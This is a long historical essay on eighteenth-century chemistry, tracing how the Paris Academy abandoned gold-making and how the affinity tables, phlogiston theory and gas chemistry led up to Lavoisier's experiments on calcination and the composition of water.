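On 15 April 1722, Homberg's former student Etienne-François Geoffroy read the Academy a paper on the tricks of dishonest gold-makers. Some hid gold under a false bottom in the crucible. Others stirred the molten metal with a hollow rod containing gold. Charles Mackay, in *The Alchymists*, a popular Victorian account, wrote that nothing less than "so able an exposure" could have undeceived the public.

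Principe points out that the exposure was more than a century old. Geoffroy had copied most of it from a 1617 book by Michael Maier, who believed in gold-making and wanted to help other practitioners recognise fakes. Maier had borrowed much of his material from a 1597 work by Heinrich Khunrath. Geoffroy did not claim that all gold-making was fraudulent, and he owned more than seventy books on transmutation.

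Geoffroy read the paper at one of the Academy's twice-yearly public meetings, where speakers almost always presented new research. Principe thinks he was making a public statement on the Academy's behalf. France was recovering from the collapse of John Law's banking scheme, which had issued more paper money than the country's gold could back. A rumour had spread that the Duke of Orléans, by then regent of France, had ordered the Academy's chemists to make gold. Principe's explanation is a conjecture based on the timing, but it would explain why Geoffroy chose such old material for a public meeting.

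Geoffroy called the gold-makers "philosophical chemists", the name they used for themselves. Fontenelle called them *alchimistes* in a scathing commentary published with the paper. He also took care to distinguish their claims from Homberg's work, although Homberg had pursued the same goal by some of the same methods.

### Whether anyone had refuted gold-making

Principe found no experiment or new theory that had refuted gold-making by the 1720s. Its opponents were still using some arguments that Geber had discussed in the thirteenth century. Many seventeenth-century philosophers had adopted the theory that all substances consist of the same basic matter. This theory had made transmutation seem easier, since it implied that any substance could become any other.

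The academicians' private papers are stronger evidence that the question was still open. According to Principe, almost all the Academy's chemists between 1720 and 1770 kept trying to make gold or defended the possibility. Geoffroy's notes show that he stayed interested after 1722. Charles Dufay ran many experiments between 1723 and 1739, and recorded that some had turned silver into gold. After Dufay died, his colleague Jean Hellot found flasks in Dufay's house for preparing the philosophers' stone, and then ran similar experiments himself. Guillaume-François Rouelle, one of the most important chemistry teachers of the century, kept a secret laboratory for this work. He told his students that the wisest and most learned chemists had believed in the stone's power, and that ignorant people had denied it.

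Principe's "almost all" includes both chemists who tried to make gold and those who only refused to call it impossible, which is a weaker commitment. Even so, these men knew the chemistry of metals as well as anyone in France, and they evidently did not think that an experiment had settled the question. Chemists gave up gold-making as a public goal before anyone had shown that it was impossible by chemical means.

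Centuries of failure did give them some evidence against gold-making. But the failures had been accumulating since the Middle Ages, so they do not explain why the Academy disowned gold-making when it did, or why people elsewhere carried on. Books in favour of gold-making kept appearing in Germany into the 1760s, and some high-ranking chemists in Sweden were still working on it in the 1750s. Principe suggests this was because those countries lacked a central scientific authority as prominent as the Academy, or because mining mattered more to their economies. He also notes that Georg Ernst Stahl, the author of the phlogiston theory, turned against gold-making at about the time he moved from a university to a court.

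Chemists also had more promising things to do. French glass and porcelain works offered skilled people a better chance of making money than the search for the stone. Medicine-making gradually lost its Paracelsian mysticism and became a respectable art, and Ball sees a good case that this part of alchemy never died out. The historian David Wootton, whose book *The Invention of Science* Ball reviews, argues that gold-making lost its appeal once chemists stopped thinking of chemical combination as transmutation. A chemist who thinks of a salt as an acid joined to a metal can find out which acid and which metal. These changes gave chemists good reason to turn to problems they could solve, but did not show whether gold could be made.

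The question of transmutation came back in the nineteenth century. By about 1850 chemists had listed more than sixty elements, and many of them thought that was too many. Atomic weights also seemed to be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, as if every element were condensed hydrogen. Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who sat on the committee that examined Tiffereau's gold, thought that research on this point might revive the search for the philosophers' stone. Principe writes that the Academy did not consider the matter closed until towards the end of the century.

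The change of name is therefore a poor guide to when chemistry became a mature science. French chemists in 1740 belonged to a more respectable profession than Homberg had, but they had no better proof that lead could not become gold.

### Cover names and missing steps

Gold-makers had reasons to be secretive long before the Academy disowned them. The earliest surviving recipes, from Egypt, are craftsmen's instructions for imitating gold, silver and jewels, and the craftsmen treated them as trade secrets. According to Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, alchemists continued to pass on their skills only to people they thought worthy. They also had reason to fear rulers, who might hang a failed gold-maker as a swindler or worry that a successful one would ruin the currency.

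Alchemists who wanted to write without revealing everything could leave out an ingredient, as John of Rupescissa may have done with salt. They could also scatter a procedure across several books, so that only a persistent reader would piece it together, or use cover names, which historians call *Decknamen*.

One such name is "sericon", the material on which the fifteenth-century English alchemist George Ripley based much of his practice. Eddy and colleagues, drawing on research by Jennifer Rampling, explain that it seems to have originally meant red lead, a lead oxide. In the seventeenth century, Starkey argued that Ripley's key material was stibnite, an antimony ore. A reader who followed Starkey would use a mineral containing no lead and still believe he was repeating Ripley's work. If the trial failed, he could not tell whether Ripley was wrong or he had misread the name. If it worked,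 he might credit Ripley, as Starkey credited Ovid with "the net".

Secrecy also made knowledge easier to lose. Distillations gives the example of an alchemists' method for making red crystals of gold chloride with chlorine gas. The method disappeared, and chemists rediscovered it only in the late nineteenth century. By then nobody could decipher the old books, and many readers took them for accounts of a spiritual journey.

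### What open publication changed

Wootton thinks publication was the decisive change. He argues that a modern science needs a "critical community capable of assessing discoveries and replicating results" as well as experiments. Alchemists worked in secret, so alchemy could not survive once learned societies expected people to publish. Ball sees some merit in this argument but finds Wootton's definition of alchemy as gold-making too restrictive.

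When an author names his materials and quantities, others can repeat the work and find any mistakes. Geoffroy's claim to have made iron appeared in the Academy's *Mémoires*, so Louis Lémery could attack it there, in a dispute that ran from 1704 to 1708. Other chemists can also build on published results. In 1700 Homberg published measurements of how much acid various alkaline earths absorb, and Principe says the paper laid the foundations for standardising analytical reagents. Standard reagents let chemists in different cities compare their results. Fontenelle missed this in his summary and dwelt on a passing remark about ground oyster shells as a remedy for stomach acid.

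A critical research community existed before alchemy and chemistry became separate subjects. Leendertz-Ford (2020), in *Anatomy of Seventeenth-Century Alchemy and Chemistry*, finds that seventeenth-century researchers formed an international community with textbooks, sound experimental methods and a readiness to challenge authorities. She also finds that they rarely tried to prove their own theories false.

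Homberg is also a difficulty for Wootton's explanation, because he published on gold-making in the Academy's own journal. In about 1720 an anonymous author used the theory from those papers in a book on making the philosophers' stone, with recipes and explanatory remarks laid out in the style of Lémery's textbook. The Academy's chemists hid their work on gold-making after the Academy had publicly disowned it, so in Paris, at least, secrecy was partly a result of the rejection.

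The Academy also did not publish everything it had. It refused Duclos permission to publish a major work on chemistry, and his long study of salts is still unpublished. Homberg died leaving a finished textbook and a request that Geoffroy publish it as soon as possible, but it never appeared. Principe suspects that the Academy did not want its name on a book containing a claim to have made gold from mercury.

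Starkey, by contrast, wrote plainly in his private notebooks but obscurely in his published books. Eighteenth-century manufacturers kept secrets for much the same commercial reasons as AI companies do now. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, confined the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger in the hope that he would make gold. Böttger instead helped work out how to make hard white porcelain, and the factory that Augustus set up at Meissen in 1710 kept the recipe as secret as an alchemist would have.

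## Chemistry before Lavoisier: affinity tables, phlogiston and the discovery of gases

Four years before his paper on the tricks of gold-makers, Etienne-François Geoffroy gave the Academy in Paris a one-page table that chemists could use to predict what would happen when they mixed many common substances. Chemists across Europe copied and enlarged it for the rest of the century. Over the same decades most of them adopted Stahl's phlogiston theory, and from the 1750s they learned to weigh gases and tell them apart. By the time Lavoisier began his work on burning, chemists had shared rules and problems, and nearly all of them accepted phlogiston as the explanation of fire, which was mistaken.

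### How to read Geoffroy's table

Geoffroy's paper of 27 August 1718, available in English as *Table of the Different Relations Observed in Chemistry between Different Substances* (1996), starts from the familiar observation that when a chemist mixes several substances, one always unites with a particular other in preference to the rest. Geoffroy inferred that if two substances are combined, and a third has more affinity for one of them, the third joins that one and drives the other out. He thought this rule was very widely true but would not call it universal, because he had not been able to try every combination. The Victorian scholar William Whewell admired him for this caution.

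The table has sixteen columns. Each column has a substance, or a class of substances, at its head and lists below it the substances that combine with it, from strongest affinity to weakest. Each listed substance will displace any below it from combination with the one at the head.

In the column for nitric acid, the metals from top to bottom are iron, copper, lead, mercury and silver. If a chemist dissolves silver in nitric acid, the result is a clear liquid. Copper is above silver, so the table predicts that a strip of copper put into the liquid will combine with the acid and force the silver out. Silver does settle on the strip, and the liquid turns blue as the copper dissolves. Iron is above copper, so an iron nail should force the copper out of the blue liquid, and it does. Silver put into the blue liquid has no effect, as the table also predicts.

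Refiners had known for two centuries that copper drives silver out of solution. The affinity table's advantage was that it covered cases a chemist hadn't tried. If copper drives out silver and iron drives out copper, then iron should drive out silver. Four well-chosen trials are enough to put five metals in order, and that order predicts the result for all ten pairs.

Geoffroy also used the table to explain an old recipe that worked for unknown reasons. According to Roth (1990), in *Etienne Francois Geoffroy's table of relations and the concept of affinity*, the recipe made calomel from iron sulphate, sea salt and mercury dissolved in nitric acid. The sulphuric acid separates from the iron and combines with the alkali in the sea salt. This frees the acid of the sea salt, which combines with the mercury to form the white product. The nitric acid has nothing left to combine with, so it escapes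 as yellow fumes. Geoffroy could then say that a chemist who starts with mercury already dissolved in nitric acid can omit the iron sulphate, because nitric acid can free the acid of sea salt by itself.

Geoffroy didn't say why a substance combines more readily with some substances than with others. He called these relationships *rapports*, or relations, and Roth thinks he chose the word to avoid both the human overtones of "affinity" and Newton's idea of attraction at a distance. Much of the table's content was already known. The left half deals with the salts that pharmacists made and the right half with metalworkers' operations, as *Die Anfänge der neuzeitlichen Chemie in der Pharmazie und Metallurgie* points out. The historian Bernard Joly, whose work Eddy and colleagues summarise, calls the table a synopsis of existing knowledge. That seems fair, but a good synopsis can also show where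 knowledge is missing. When the Scottish physician Joseph Black began to study magnesia (a white powder that doctors gave as a mild laxative), one of the first things he wanted to know was its place in Geoffroy's table.

### Where the table failed

Critics at the Academy found exceptions within two years. In the columns for acids, Geoffroy had put ammonia above the "absorbent earths", a class that included limestone, so limestone should not drive ammonia out of its salts. But quicklime, which is made by strongly heating limestone, does so readily. Geoffroy answered that quicklime was a different substance from limestone and contained an alkali stronger than ammonia, though he could not prove it. When critics pointed out that iron filings also release ammonia, he replied that filings are not the same as solid iron, an answer Roth finds less convincing.

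Heat was one reason affinity tables could fail, because an order of affinities was reliable only at a given temperature. In *Experiments upon magnesia alba, Quicklime, and some other Alcaline Substances*, Black describes warming magnesia for six days with a solution of sal ammoniac, a salt of ammonia. The ammonia slowly passed over into another vessel, and the acid stayed behind with the magnesia. When he mixed the two liquids again after they had cooled, the ammonia recombined with the acid and the magnesia precipitated. Ammonia had the stronger affinity for the acid in the cold, but gentle warmth was enough to drive the ammonia off as vapour and reverse the result.

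The Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman tried to deal with this in 1775 by giving two orders of affinity, one for reactions in water and one for reactions in the furnace. His table eventually had 59 columns. He calculated that completing it would take more than 30,000 further experiments, and he asked other chemists to help.

Greenberg (2026), in *Attempts During the Eighteenth Century to Quantitate Chemical Affinities*, notes that a chemist could read a single displacement from one column of an affinity table, but could not reliably predict reactions in which two compounds exchange partners. For example, potash and silver both hold sulphuric acid more strongly than nitric acid. A chemist who mixes potassium sulphate with silver nitrate therefore cannot tell from the order alone whether the potash or the silver will end up with the sulphuric acid.

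Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a lawyer and chemist from Dijon, proposed in 1786 to settle such cases by assigning numbers to affinities. He gave potash an affinity of 9 for sulphuric acid and 8 for nitric acid, and gave silver 4 and 2. If potash starts out combined with sulphuric acid and silver with nitric acid, the total affinity is 9 + 2 = 11. Swapping the acids gives 8 + 4 = 12, so the exchange should take place. But Guyton had no independent way to measure affinities and mostly chose numbers that fitted known results. Roth suspects that Guyton used the method more to rationalise reactions than to predict them.

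Mistakes in the affinity tables could be expensive. During the French Revolution caustic soda was scarce, and the tables suggested that it could be made by decomposing sea salt with baryta, an earth containing barium. Manufacturers made dozens of tons of baryta before they found that the reaction doesn't happen. Early in the nineteenth century Claude Berthollet identified a deeper fault in the tables. The outcome of a reaction depends on how much of each substance is present as well as on their affinities, and a stronger affinity need not produce a complete separation.

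Museo Galileo's *Affinity tables* attributes the tables' popularity mostly to the hope that they would reveal the general laws of chemistry, and describes their predictive power as limited. This is true of the tables as a universal scheme, but it understates how useful individual columns were, since a refiner recovering silver could rely on the order of the metals.

### One process in two directions

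Unlike Geoffroy's table, which only ranked substances, Georg Ernst Stahl's phlogiston theory described what combustible substances were made of. It built on the old idea that a body burns because it contains a principle of inflammability, and it connected several processes that seem quite different.

According to this theory, wood, oil and charcoal contain a lot of phlogiston. When they burn, the phlogiston escapes with heat and light and leaves the ash behind. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so it must be nearly all phlogiston.

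Stahl thought that metals contained phlogiston too. When a smith keeps tin melted in the open air, a grey powder, or calx, forms on its surface. According to Stahl, the tin had lost its phlogiston, as burning wood does, but more slowly, and the calx was what remained. He therefore considered a metal to be a compound of calx and phlogiston, and the calx to be the simpler substance.

If this is right, anyone who puts phlogiston back into the calx should get the metal back. Stahl described how to do it. When he stirred a little oil, pitch or tallow into the powder on the hot tin, the powder turned into tin again. Charcoal had the same effect, and this explained what smelters had been doing for thousands of years. Most ores were like calxes, and the charcoal in the furnace supplied the phlogiston that made them into metal. Calcination and smelting were the same process run in opposite directions:

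metal → calx + phlogiston (calcination)

calx + phlogiston from charcoal → metal (smelting)

Stahl's most famous experiment extended the scheme beyond metals. Burning sulphur gives sulphuric acid, so he reasoned that sulphur must be this acid combined with phlogiston. Neither the acid nor its salts will burn, but when he treated the acid with powdered charcoal he obtained sulphur, which burns easily. He seemed to have transferred the ability to burn from the charcoal to the acid.

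The theory also explained why burning needs air. It held that air carried phlogiston away but could absorb only a limited amount, so a candle in a closed jar would go out. Stahl thought the atmosphere never filled up because plants removed phlogiston from it.

A modern chemist would accept nearly all these connections but say that the transfer runs the other way. Burning and calcination are the same kind of process, and smelting undoes it. Stahl thought that a metal loses phlogiston when it is calcined, but it actually gains oxygen from the air, and charcoal restores the metal by removing that oxygen. The theory grouped the right processes together, and chemists could use it in the furnace and the laboratory without noticing that it was backwards.

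Phlogiston may have mattered less to chemists' daily work than later accounts suggest. Stewart (2012), in *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain*, reports the historian Mi Gyung Kim's argument that phlogiston was one fairly ordinary substance among many, and that French chemists' organised research was on salts. Geoffroy's table lists phlogiston, as the "oily principle", among the substances that combine with sulphuric acid.

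### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

If calcination removes something, the calx should weigh less than the metal, but it weighs more. A hundred grams of tin give about 127 grams of calx. Chemists knew long before Stahl that some metals gain weight this way, and his followers offered several explanations.

Stahl gave several explanations for why a metal gains weight when it becomes a calx. One was that the calx is heavier because it is denser. This confuses density with weight, and calxes are in fact less dense than metals, as Boyle already knew. Boyle's own explanation was that particles of fire passed through the glass vessel and lodged in the metal, but Stahl did not accept it.

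In 1764 a French chemist named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston was naturally light, so that a metal became heavier when it lost some. One critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would be against him. In 1772 Guyton showed that metals gain weight in calcination as a general rule. He suggested instead that phlogiston does have weight but is lighter than air, so it buoys the metal up as a cork buoys a fishing net.

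Buoyancy cannot explain the difference in weight. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, so for buoyancy to account for 27 grams, the tin would have to displace about 22 litres more air than its calx does. But 100 grams of tin take up only about 14 millilitres.

The best phlogiston-based explanation of why metals gain weight when they calcine came in the 1770s. It held that a metal might lose phlogiston and at the same time take in something heavier from the air. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who wrote the leading French textbook, conceded in 1778 that none of the earlier explanations was satisfactory. He accepted that metals absorb air when they calcine, but he kept phlogiston in his theory.

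His position was consistent. A balance records only the difference between what a body gains and what it loses. If tin becomes 27 grams heavier, it may have gained 27 grams and lost nothing, or gained 30 and lost 3. Weighing the solid more carefully cannot show which happened, so a chemist has to measure the air as well.

### Hales's trough and Black's missing weight

For most of chemistry's history, the gases produced in experiments had escaped. Van Helmont had reasoned that most of his charcoal turned into gas, but he had no way to collect it, and the vessel burst if he sealed it.

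Stephen Hales, an English clergyman who studied the movement of sap in plants, published a solution in 1727. He heated his materials in an iron gun barrel and joined its mouth to a bent pipe. The pipe led under the rim of a large glass vessel filled with water and hung upside down in a tub. The gas bubbled up into the glass and pushed the water out, and he read off the volume. Because the gas collected in a separate vessel, the fire could no longer spoil the measurement, and the receiver could be as large as he liked.

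Hales found that many solids give off surprising quantities of gas. He heated saltpetre and red lead, among other things, and both release oxygen. But he regarded all his gases as ordinary air with varying impurities, so he measured how much gas he had and did little to find out what kind it was. He therefore didn't discover oxygen, even though he had the apparatus to collect it.

Black showed in the 1750s that at least one of these "airs" was a distinct substance with its own chemical affinities. He heated three ounces of magnesia in a closed glass retort and caught whatever condensed. The magnesia lost 750 grains (a grain is about 65 milligrams), but the receiver held only 300 grains of watery liquid. Black concluded that most of the missing 450 grains was air that had been fixed in the solid. He knew from Hales that alkaline salts contain such air. He called it "fixed air", and it is now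 called carbon dioxide.

He turned chalk into quicklime and back again, weighing it at each stage. He heated 120 grains of chalk until it became quicklime, which weighed 68 grains. The chalk had lost 52 grains, or 43 per cent of its weight, and the modern figure is 44. He then put the quicklime into a solution of an ordinary alkali, which contains fixed air, and got back 118 grains of a powder that behaved like chalk in every test. When he dissolved another 120 grains of chalk in acid, it fizzed and lost 48 grains. Quicklime made from the same amount of chalk needed almost exactly as much acid, but it didn't fizz and lost no weight.

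Quicklime burns the skin, but chalk does not. Chemists had commonly explained this by supposing that fiery matter entered the lime in the kiln. Black argued instead that the earth itself was caustic, and that fixed air neutralized it in chalk much as an acid and an alkali neutralize each other in a salt. This also resolved the old dispute about Geoffroy's table. Geoffroy was right that quicklime is a different substance from limestone, but it differs only because it has lost its fixed air.

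Black then treated fixed air as another substance with affinities. He shook 27 grains of magnesia with lime-water for four days. The water became pure and tasteless, and the powder's weight rose to 37 grains. Lime attracts fixed air more strongly than magnesia does, so the lime had taken the air from the magnesia, combined with it and settled out of the water into the powder.

Black's work exposed a mistake in some of the most careful measurements of the previous generation. To find how much solid acid a liquid acid contains, Wilhelm Homberg had added the liquid to a weighed alkali, dried the product and taken the increase in weight as the weight of the acid. Black pointed out that the alkali also loses weight. In his own trial, 120 grains of alkali gave off 28 grains as it fizzed, nearly all of it fixed air. Homberg's figures were wrong because he had not accounted for this gas, and more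 careful weighing would not have corrected them.

### Cavendish's inflammable air

Black inferred his gas mostly from the weight that disappeared. Henry Cavendish, a wealthy and reclusive Englishman, collected gases in bottles and measured them directly. His *Three Papers, Containing Experiments on Factitious Air* (1766) describes a bottle of metal and acid with a bent glass tube ground into its neck, leading under a second bottle full of water. Whewell credited him with inventing this apparatus, the pneumatic trough, though Hales had collected gases over water almost forty years earlier.

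Cavendish dissolved zinc, iron and tin in dilute sulphuric acid or hydrochloric acid and obtained an "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. An ounce of zinc gave 356 times the volume of an ounce of water with either acid. An ounce of iron gave 412 times the volume of an ounce of water, however much he diluted the sulphuric acid. He mixed the gas with common air in different proportions and lit the mixtures in a quart bottle. A mixture with one tenth inflammable air made hardly a sound. At three tenths it made a very loud bang, and at eight tenths the gas burned quietly at the neck of the bottle. He concluded that inflammable air could not burn without common air.

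Cavendish then tried to weigh the gas. A bladder containing 80 ounce measures of it became about 41 grains heavier when he squeezed the gas out, because the gas was lighter than the air around it. If common air is 800 times lighter than water, the same volume of air weighs 48 grains, so the gas weighs 7 and is about seven times lighter than air. If the figure is 850 instead, the gas is nearly eleven times lighter. Cavendish saw that a small uncertainty in the density of common air made a large difference to the result, so he changed his method. He weighed a whole apparatus before and after 254 grains of zinc dissolved in it, and passed the escaping gas through dry potash to trap any spray or moisture. After a small correction, the escaped gas weighed 10¾ grains, which made it about ten and a half times lighter than common air. The modern figure is about fourteen times.

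Cavendish thought the gas was phlogiston released from the metal. He had good reasons, since the gas seemed the same whichever acid he used, and its amount depended on the metal. In 1782 the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan argued that inflammable air was pure phlogiston. If so, it should turn a calx back into metal, as charcoal does, and when this was tested, it did. A modern chemist would say that the hydrogen removed oxygen from the calx.

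This success made the problem of weight worse. Once chemists identified phlogiston with a gas they could weigh, they could not easily maintain that a metal grew heavier simply by losing it. Cavendish later changed his mind and concluded that inflammable air was water combined with phlogiston. Stewart points out that by 1783 Cavendish, Kirwan and Lavoisier agreed on how to make and recognise the gas, but each had a different view of what it was.

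### Two preparations of oxygen

Joseph Priestley, an English minister, became the most prolific discoverer of gases. He often replaced the water in the trough with mercury, which let him collect gases that water dissolves. One of these was hydrogen chloride, which Cavendish had obtained by heating copper in hydrochloric acid. Priestley showed that heating the acid alone produced the gas.

In August 1774 Priestley put some red calx of mercury in a glass vial, filled the rest with mercury and turned the vial upside down in a basin of mercury, so that it contained no air. He focused sunlight on the calx with a large lens. The calx turned into liquid mercury and gave off a gas. Water did not absorb this gas, and a candle burned in it with a remarkably strong flame.

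He had come close to finding the new gas earlier, when he heated red lead and collected four or five times its bulk of gas. He ended that experiment without waiting to see how much more would come, and when he found that water absorbed what he had collected, he took it for fixed air. Once he knew what to look for, he got the new gas from red lead as well. A trial with white lead showed him that fixed air came off first and the purer gas last, so it mattered when he collected the gas.

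According to phlogiston theory, a flame goes out when the surrounding air is full of phlogiston, so Priestley reasoned that a gas in which flames burned so well must contain very little of it. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air" and placed it at one end of a scale, with gases loaded with phlogiston at the other end and common air in between. But the experiment was hard to reconcile with the theory, because Stahl's followers held that a calx needed phlogiston to become a metal again, and Priestley's vial had contained no charcoal to supply it.

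The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made the same gas earlier, though his book did not appear until 1777. He made it by heating saltpetre, mercury calx, or a mixture of strong acid and a black ore of manganese, and caught it in a bladder tied to the neck of the retort. He called it "fire air" and also explained it by phlogiston. Lavoisier, who later named the gas oxygen, gave it a quite different role in burning.

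Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Air and Water*, consider distinguishing between kinds of air a major achievement of the period. Believers in phlogiston discovered most of these gases, and the theory suggested some of their experiments. They could also fit each new gas into the theory, which made it easier to overlook how badly the theory was working.

### Was chemistry's revolution late?

In *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949), the historian Herbert Butterfield titled a chapter "The Postponed Scientific Revolution in Chemistry". Astronomy and mechanics had their revolution in the seventeenth century, but chemistry did not have one until Lavoisier, about a hundred years after Newton's *Principia*. Butterfield thought that experiments and technical skill could not produce a modern science without an adequate framework of ideas, and that the phlogiston theory had made the right framework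 harder to find.

In 1989 Frederic L. Holmes complained that historians treated eighteenth-century chemistry as background to Lavoisier's revolution. He looked instead at what chemists at the Paris Academy and in Germany and Sweden spent their time on, and found long, productive programmes of research on salts and plant materials. These chemists had developed ways to analyse substances in solution that owed little to either phlogiston or the study of gases. In a passage that Eddy and colleagues quote, Holmes argued that if this picture is right, Lavoisier's revolution "cannot have overturned the science of chemistry as a whole", but changed large areas of a science that already existed.

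Later historians have added to Holmes's case. Hjalmar Fors found that Swedish mining chemists were treating individual metals as basic units of matter well before Lavoisier, because metals behaved that way in their assays. This makes Lavoisier's list of elements look less sudden. Stern (2014), in *Jacob's Ladder and Scientific Ontologies*, stresses how much effort went into preserving the objects of the older chemistry during Lavoisier's reform. Eddy and colleagues now prefer to speak of a series of chemical revolutions, many of them in instruments and workshop practice.

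By calling chemistry's revolution "postponed", Butterfield assumes that it could have happened in about 1690, on the same timetable as physics. The work on gases makes this doubtful. A chemist in 1690 could read van Helmont's descriptions of gases that differed from common air, but he had no trough to collect them in, no reliable way to tell them apart, and no way to discover what tin takes from the air. However, the productive research on salts that Holmes describes did not correct the theory of burning, and might have continued for a long time without doing so. Butterfield therefore gives the better account of the problem of burning, although Holmes describes the field as a whole better.

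Chemistry matured sooner on some problems than on others. In 1760 a chemist could correctly predict which metals would displace silver from nitric acid, but if asked why tin gains weight when heated, he would have confidently given a wrong answer based on phlogiston.

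## How Lavoisier's chemistry replaced phlogiston

Antoine Lavoisier measured the air as well as the metal to find out why a metal gains weight when it turns to calx. Between 1772 and 1785 he used this method on sulphur, phosphorus, several metals and finally water, and arrived at a theory of burning that did not involve phlogiston. Most French authors on chemistry had accepted it by 1789. The theory was wrong about acids and heat, and philosophers still disagree about whether chemists had to adopt it given the evidence.

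### From phosphorus to tin

Early in 1772 Lavoisier learned of Guyton's finding that metals in general gain weight when they calcine. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes how Lavoisier then put phosphorus or sulphur under an upturned glass standing in water and heated it with a burning lens. The phosphorus or sulphur gained weight, and the volume of air in the glass shrank.

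Lavoisier set out his ideas in three sealed notes, which he left with the Academy in Paris. In the first he proposed that phosphorus absorbs air as it burns. In the second he added that it gives off phlogiston at the same time. In the third he suggested that the absorption of air alone could explain the result. He thought he might be able to do without phlogiston, but he had no evidence against it yet.

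In 1774, following a research plan he had drawn up the year before, Lavoisier sealed some tin in a glass vessel, weighed the vessel and heated it until part of the tin had turned to calx. If Boyle was right that particles of fire pass through glass and lodge in the metal, heating should have made the sealed vessel heavier, but it did not. The total weight rose only when Lavoisier opened the vessel and air rushed in, and it rose by about as much as the tin had gained. *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2018) credits him with showing that the weight a metal gains in a closed vessel roughly equals the weight of the air it absorbs.

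The phlogiston theory had lacked this measurement. A metal might still lose phlogiston while it took in air, as Macquer argued in 1778. But if the air lost as much weight as the metal gained, any phlogiston that escaped must have weighed too little for Lavoisier to detect.

### The mercury experiment

Lavoisier's 1789 textbook, *Elements of Chemistry*, gives the measurements from his best-known experiment. He put four ounces of mercury in a glass flask whose long neck he had bent so that it opened under a bell-glass standing in a trough of mercury. The flask and bell-glass together held about 50 cubic inches of air, roughly a litre. He kept the mercury in the flask close to boiling for twelve days. On the second day, red specks appeared on its surface. They grew in size and number for another four or five days, then stopped.

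After the apparatus cooled, Lavoisier corrected the volume for temperature and pressure and found that between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained. A candle went out in it at once, and animals suffocated in seconds. He collected the red calx, which weighed 45 grains.

Then he heated the calx by itself in a small retort until the glass was almost red hot. The calx disappeared. In its place he had 41½ grains of liquid mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned with dazzling brightness.

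The volumes agree, since the air had lost 7 or 8 cubic inches and the calx gave 7 or 8 back. The weights agree as well. Lavoisier found that this gas weighs about half a grain per cubic inch, so he had between 3½ and 4 grains of it:

41½ grains of mercury + 3½ to 4 grains of gas = 45 to 45½ grains

He had started with 45 grains of calx, which by modern atomic weights contains 41.7 grains of mercury and 3.3 of oxygen. As a last check, he mixed the recovered gas with the 42 cubic inches of bad air, and the mixture behaved like ordinary air.

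Lavoisier's published account simplifies the work behind it. He says he had to repeat the experiment several times because it was hard to keep all the air and collect all the calx in one attempt, and he warns that he will often report two or three experiments as one. Mercury does not absorb all the oxygen in the air, so he could not determine the air's composition from this experiment. Elsewhere, he gave the proportions as 27 parts of oxygen to 73 of the other gas by weight. The modern figure is 23 to 77.

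Lavoisier also claims that he, Priestley and Scheele discovered the gas at almost the same time. This overstates his part in the discovery, since by Kusch's account he knew of the other two men's experiments and repeated them. His own contribution was to run the process in both directions and explain what the gas was doing.

Priestley could still explain how the mercury had recovered its phlogiston without charcoal. He held that the red calx already contained phlogiston, bound up in fixed air, and that a careful experimenter would always detect some fixed air when heating it. Lavoisier replied that any fixed air came from dirty equipment or impure materials. They therefore disagreed about both what the experiment produced and how to interpret it, and neither could settle the dispute with his own results.

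### Taking water apart

The strongest evidence for phlogiston in the early 1780s was that inflammable air could turn a calx back into metal. In 1783 Priestley heated lead calx in a glass of this gas standing over water. The volume of gas fell, and he concluded that the lead had absorbed it. Lavoisier could explain the change to metal as the calx losing its oxygen, but he could not say where the inflammable air had gone.

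In 1781 Cavendish had already exploded inflammable air with Priestley's dephlogisticated air and obtained drops of water, but he did not recognise that this explained Priestley's result. Lavoisier concluded that water was a compound of the two gases. In Priestley's experiment, then, the inflammable air had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. Priestley could easily have missed a few extra drops, since his glass was standing in water.

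To support this, Lavoisier decomposed water and then put it back together. In *Elements of Chemistry*, he first describes a trial in which he boiled water in a retort, passed the steam through an empty red-hot glass tube and cooled it at the far end. He got back all the water and no gas, which showed that heat alone did not change the water.

Next he put 274 grains of soft iron in the tube, and 100 grains of water disappeared. The iron became 85 grains heavier and turned into the same black substance it forms when it burns in oxygen. He also collected 416 cubic inches of inflammable gas, which weighed 15 grains. The weight the iron gained and the weight of the gas add up to the weight of the missing water. When he used 28 grains of charcoal instead, the charcoal vanished along with 85.7 grains of water, and he obtained 100 grains of carbon dioxide and 13.7 grains of inflammable gas. The charcoal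 and water consumed weighed 113.7 grains in total, the same as the gases produced, though he says he had adjusted the figures to allow for a little charcoal carried off in the inflammable gas.

Lavoisier and his colleague Jean-Baptiste Meusnier also carried out the reverse process, burning a jet of hydrogen in a glass globe of oxygen. Water ran down the inside of the globe. They calculated that 85 parts of oxygen and 15 of hydrogen by weight make 100 parts of water.

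Lavoisier thought his proportions of oxygen and hydrogen in water could not be wrong by as much as one part in two hundred, but the true proportions are about 89 to 11 by weight, so he had a third too much hydrogen. At a large public demonstration in 1785, he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings and gave the share of oxygen as 0.86866273, which is wrong from the second decimal place. The total weight can balance even when the weights of both gases are wrong, if one is too high and the other too low by the same amount. His conclusion that water is a compound did not depend on the exact proportions, but his opponents had good reason to doubt his precision, and many did.

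They could also accept the weights and reject the conclusion. Cavendish believed that water was an element and was already present in both gases. In his view inflammable air was water with phlogiston added, and dephlogisticated air was water with phlogiston removed:

(water + phlogiston) + (water − phlogiston) = water

If phlogiston weighs almost nothing, Cavendish's view that the gases contained water fits the measured weights as well as Lavoisier's explanation does. But Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Cavendish had no direct evidence for this view. Richard Kirwan, who also believed in phlogiston, rejected the idea that inflammable air contained water.

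### Elements, weights and names

Lavoisier reversed Stahl's view that a calx is simpler than its metal. He could make red calx from mercury and oxygen and split it back into the two, but no one could split the mercury.

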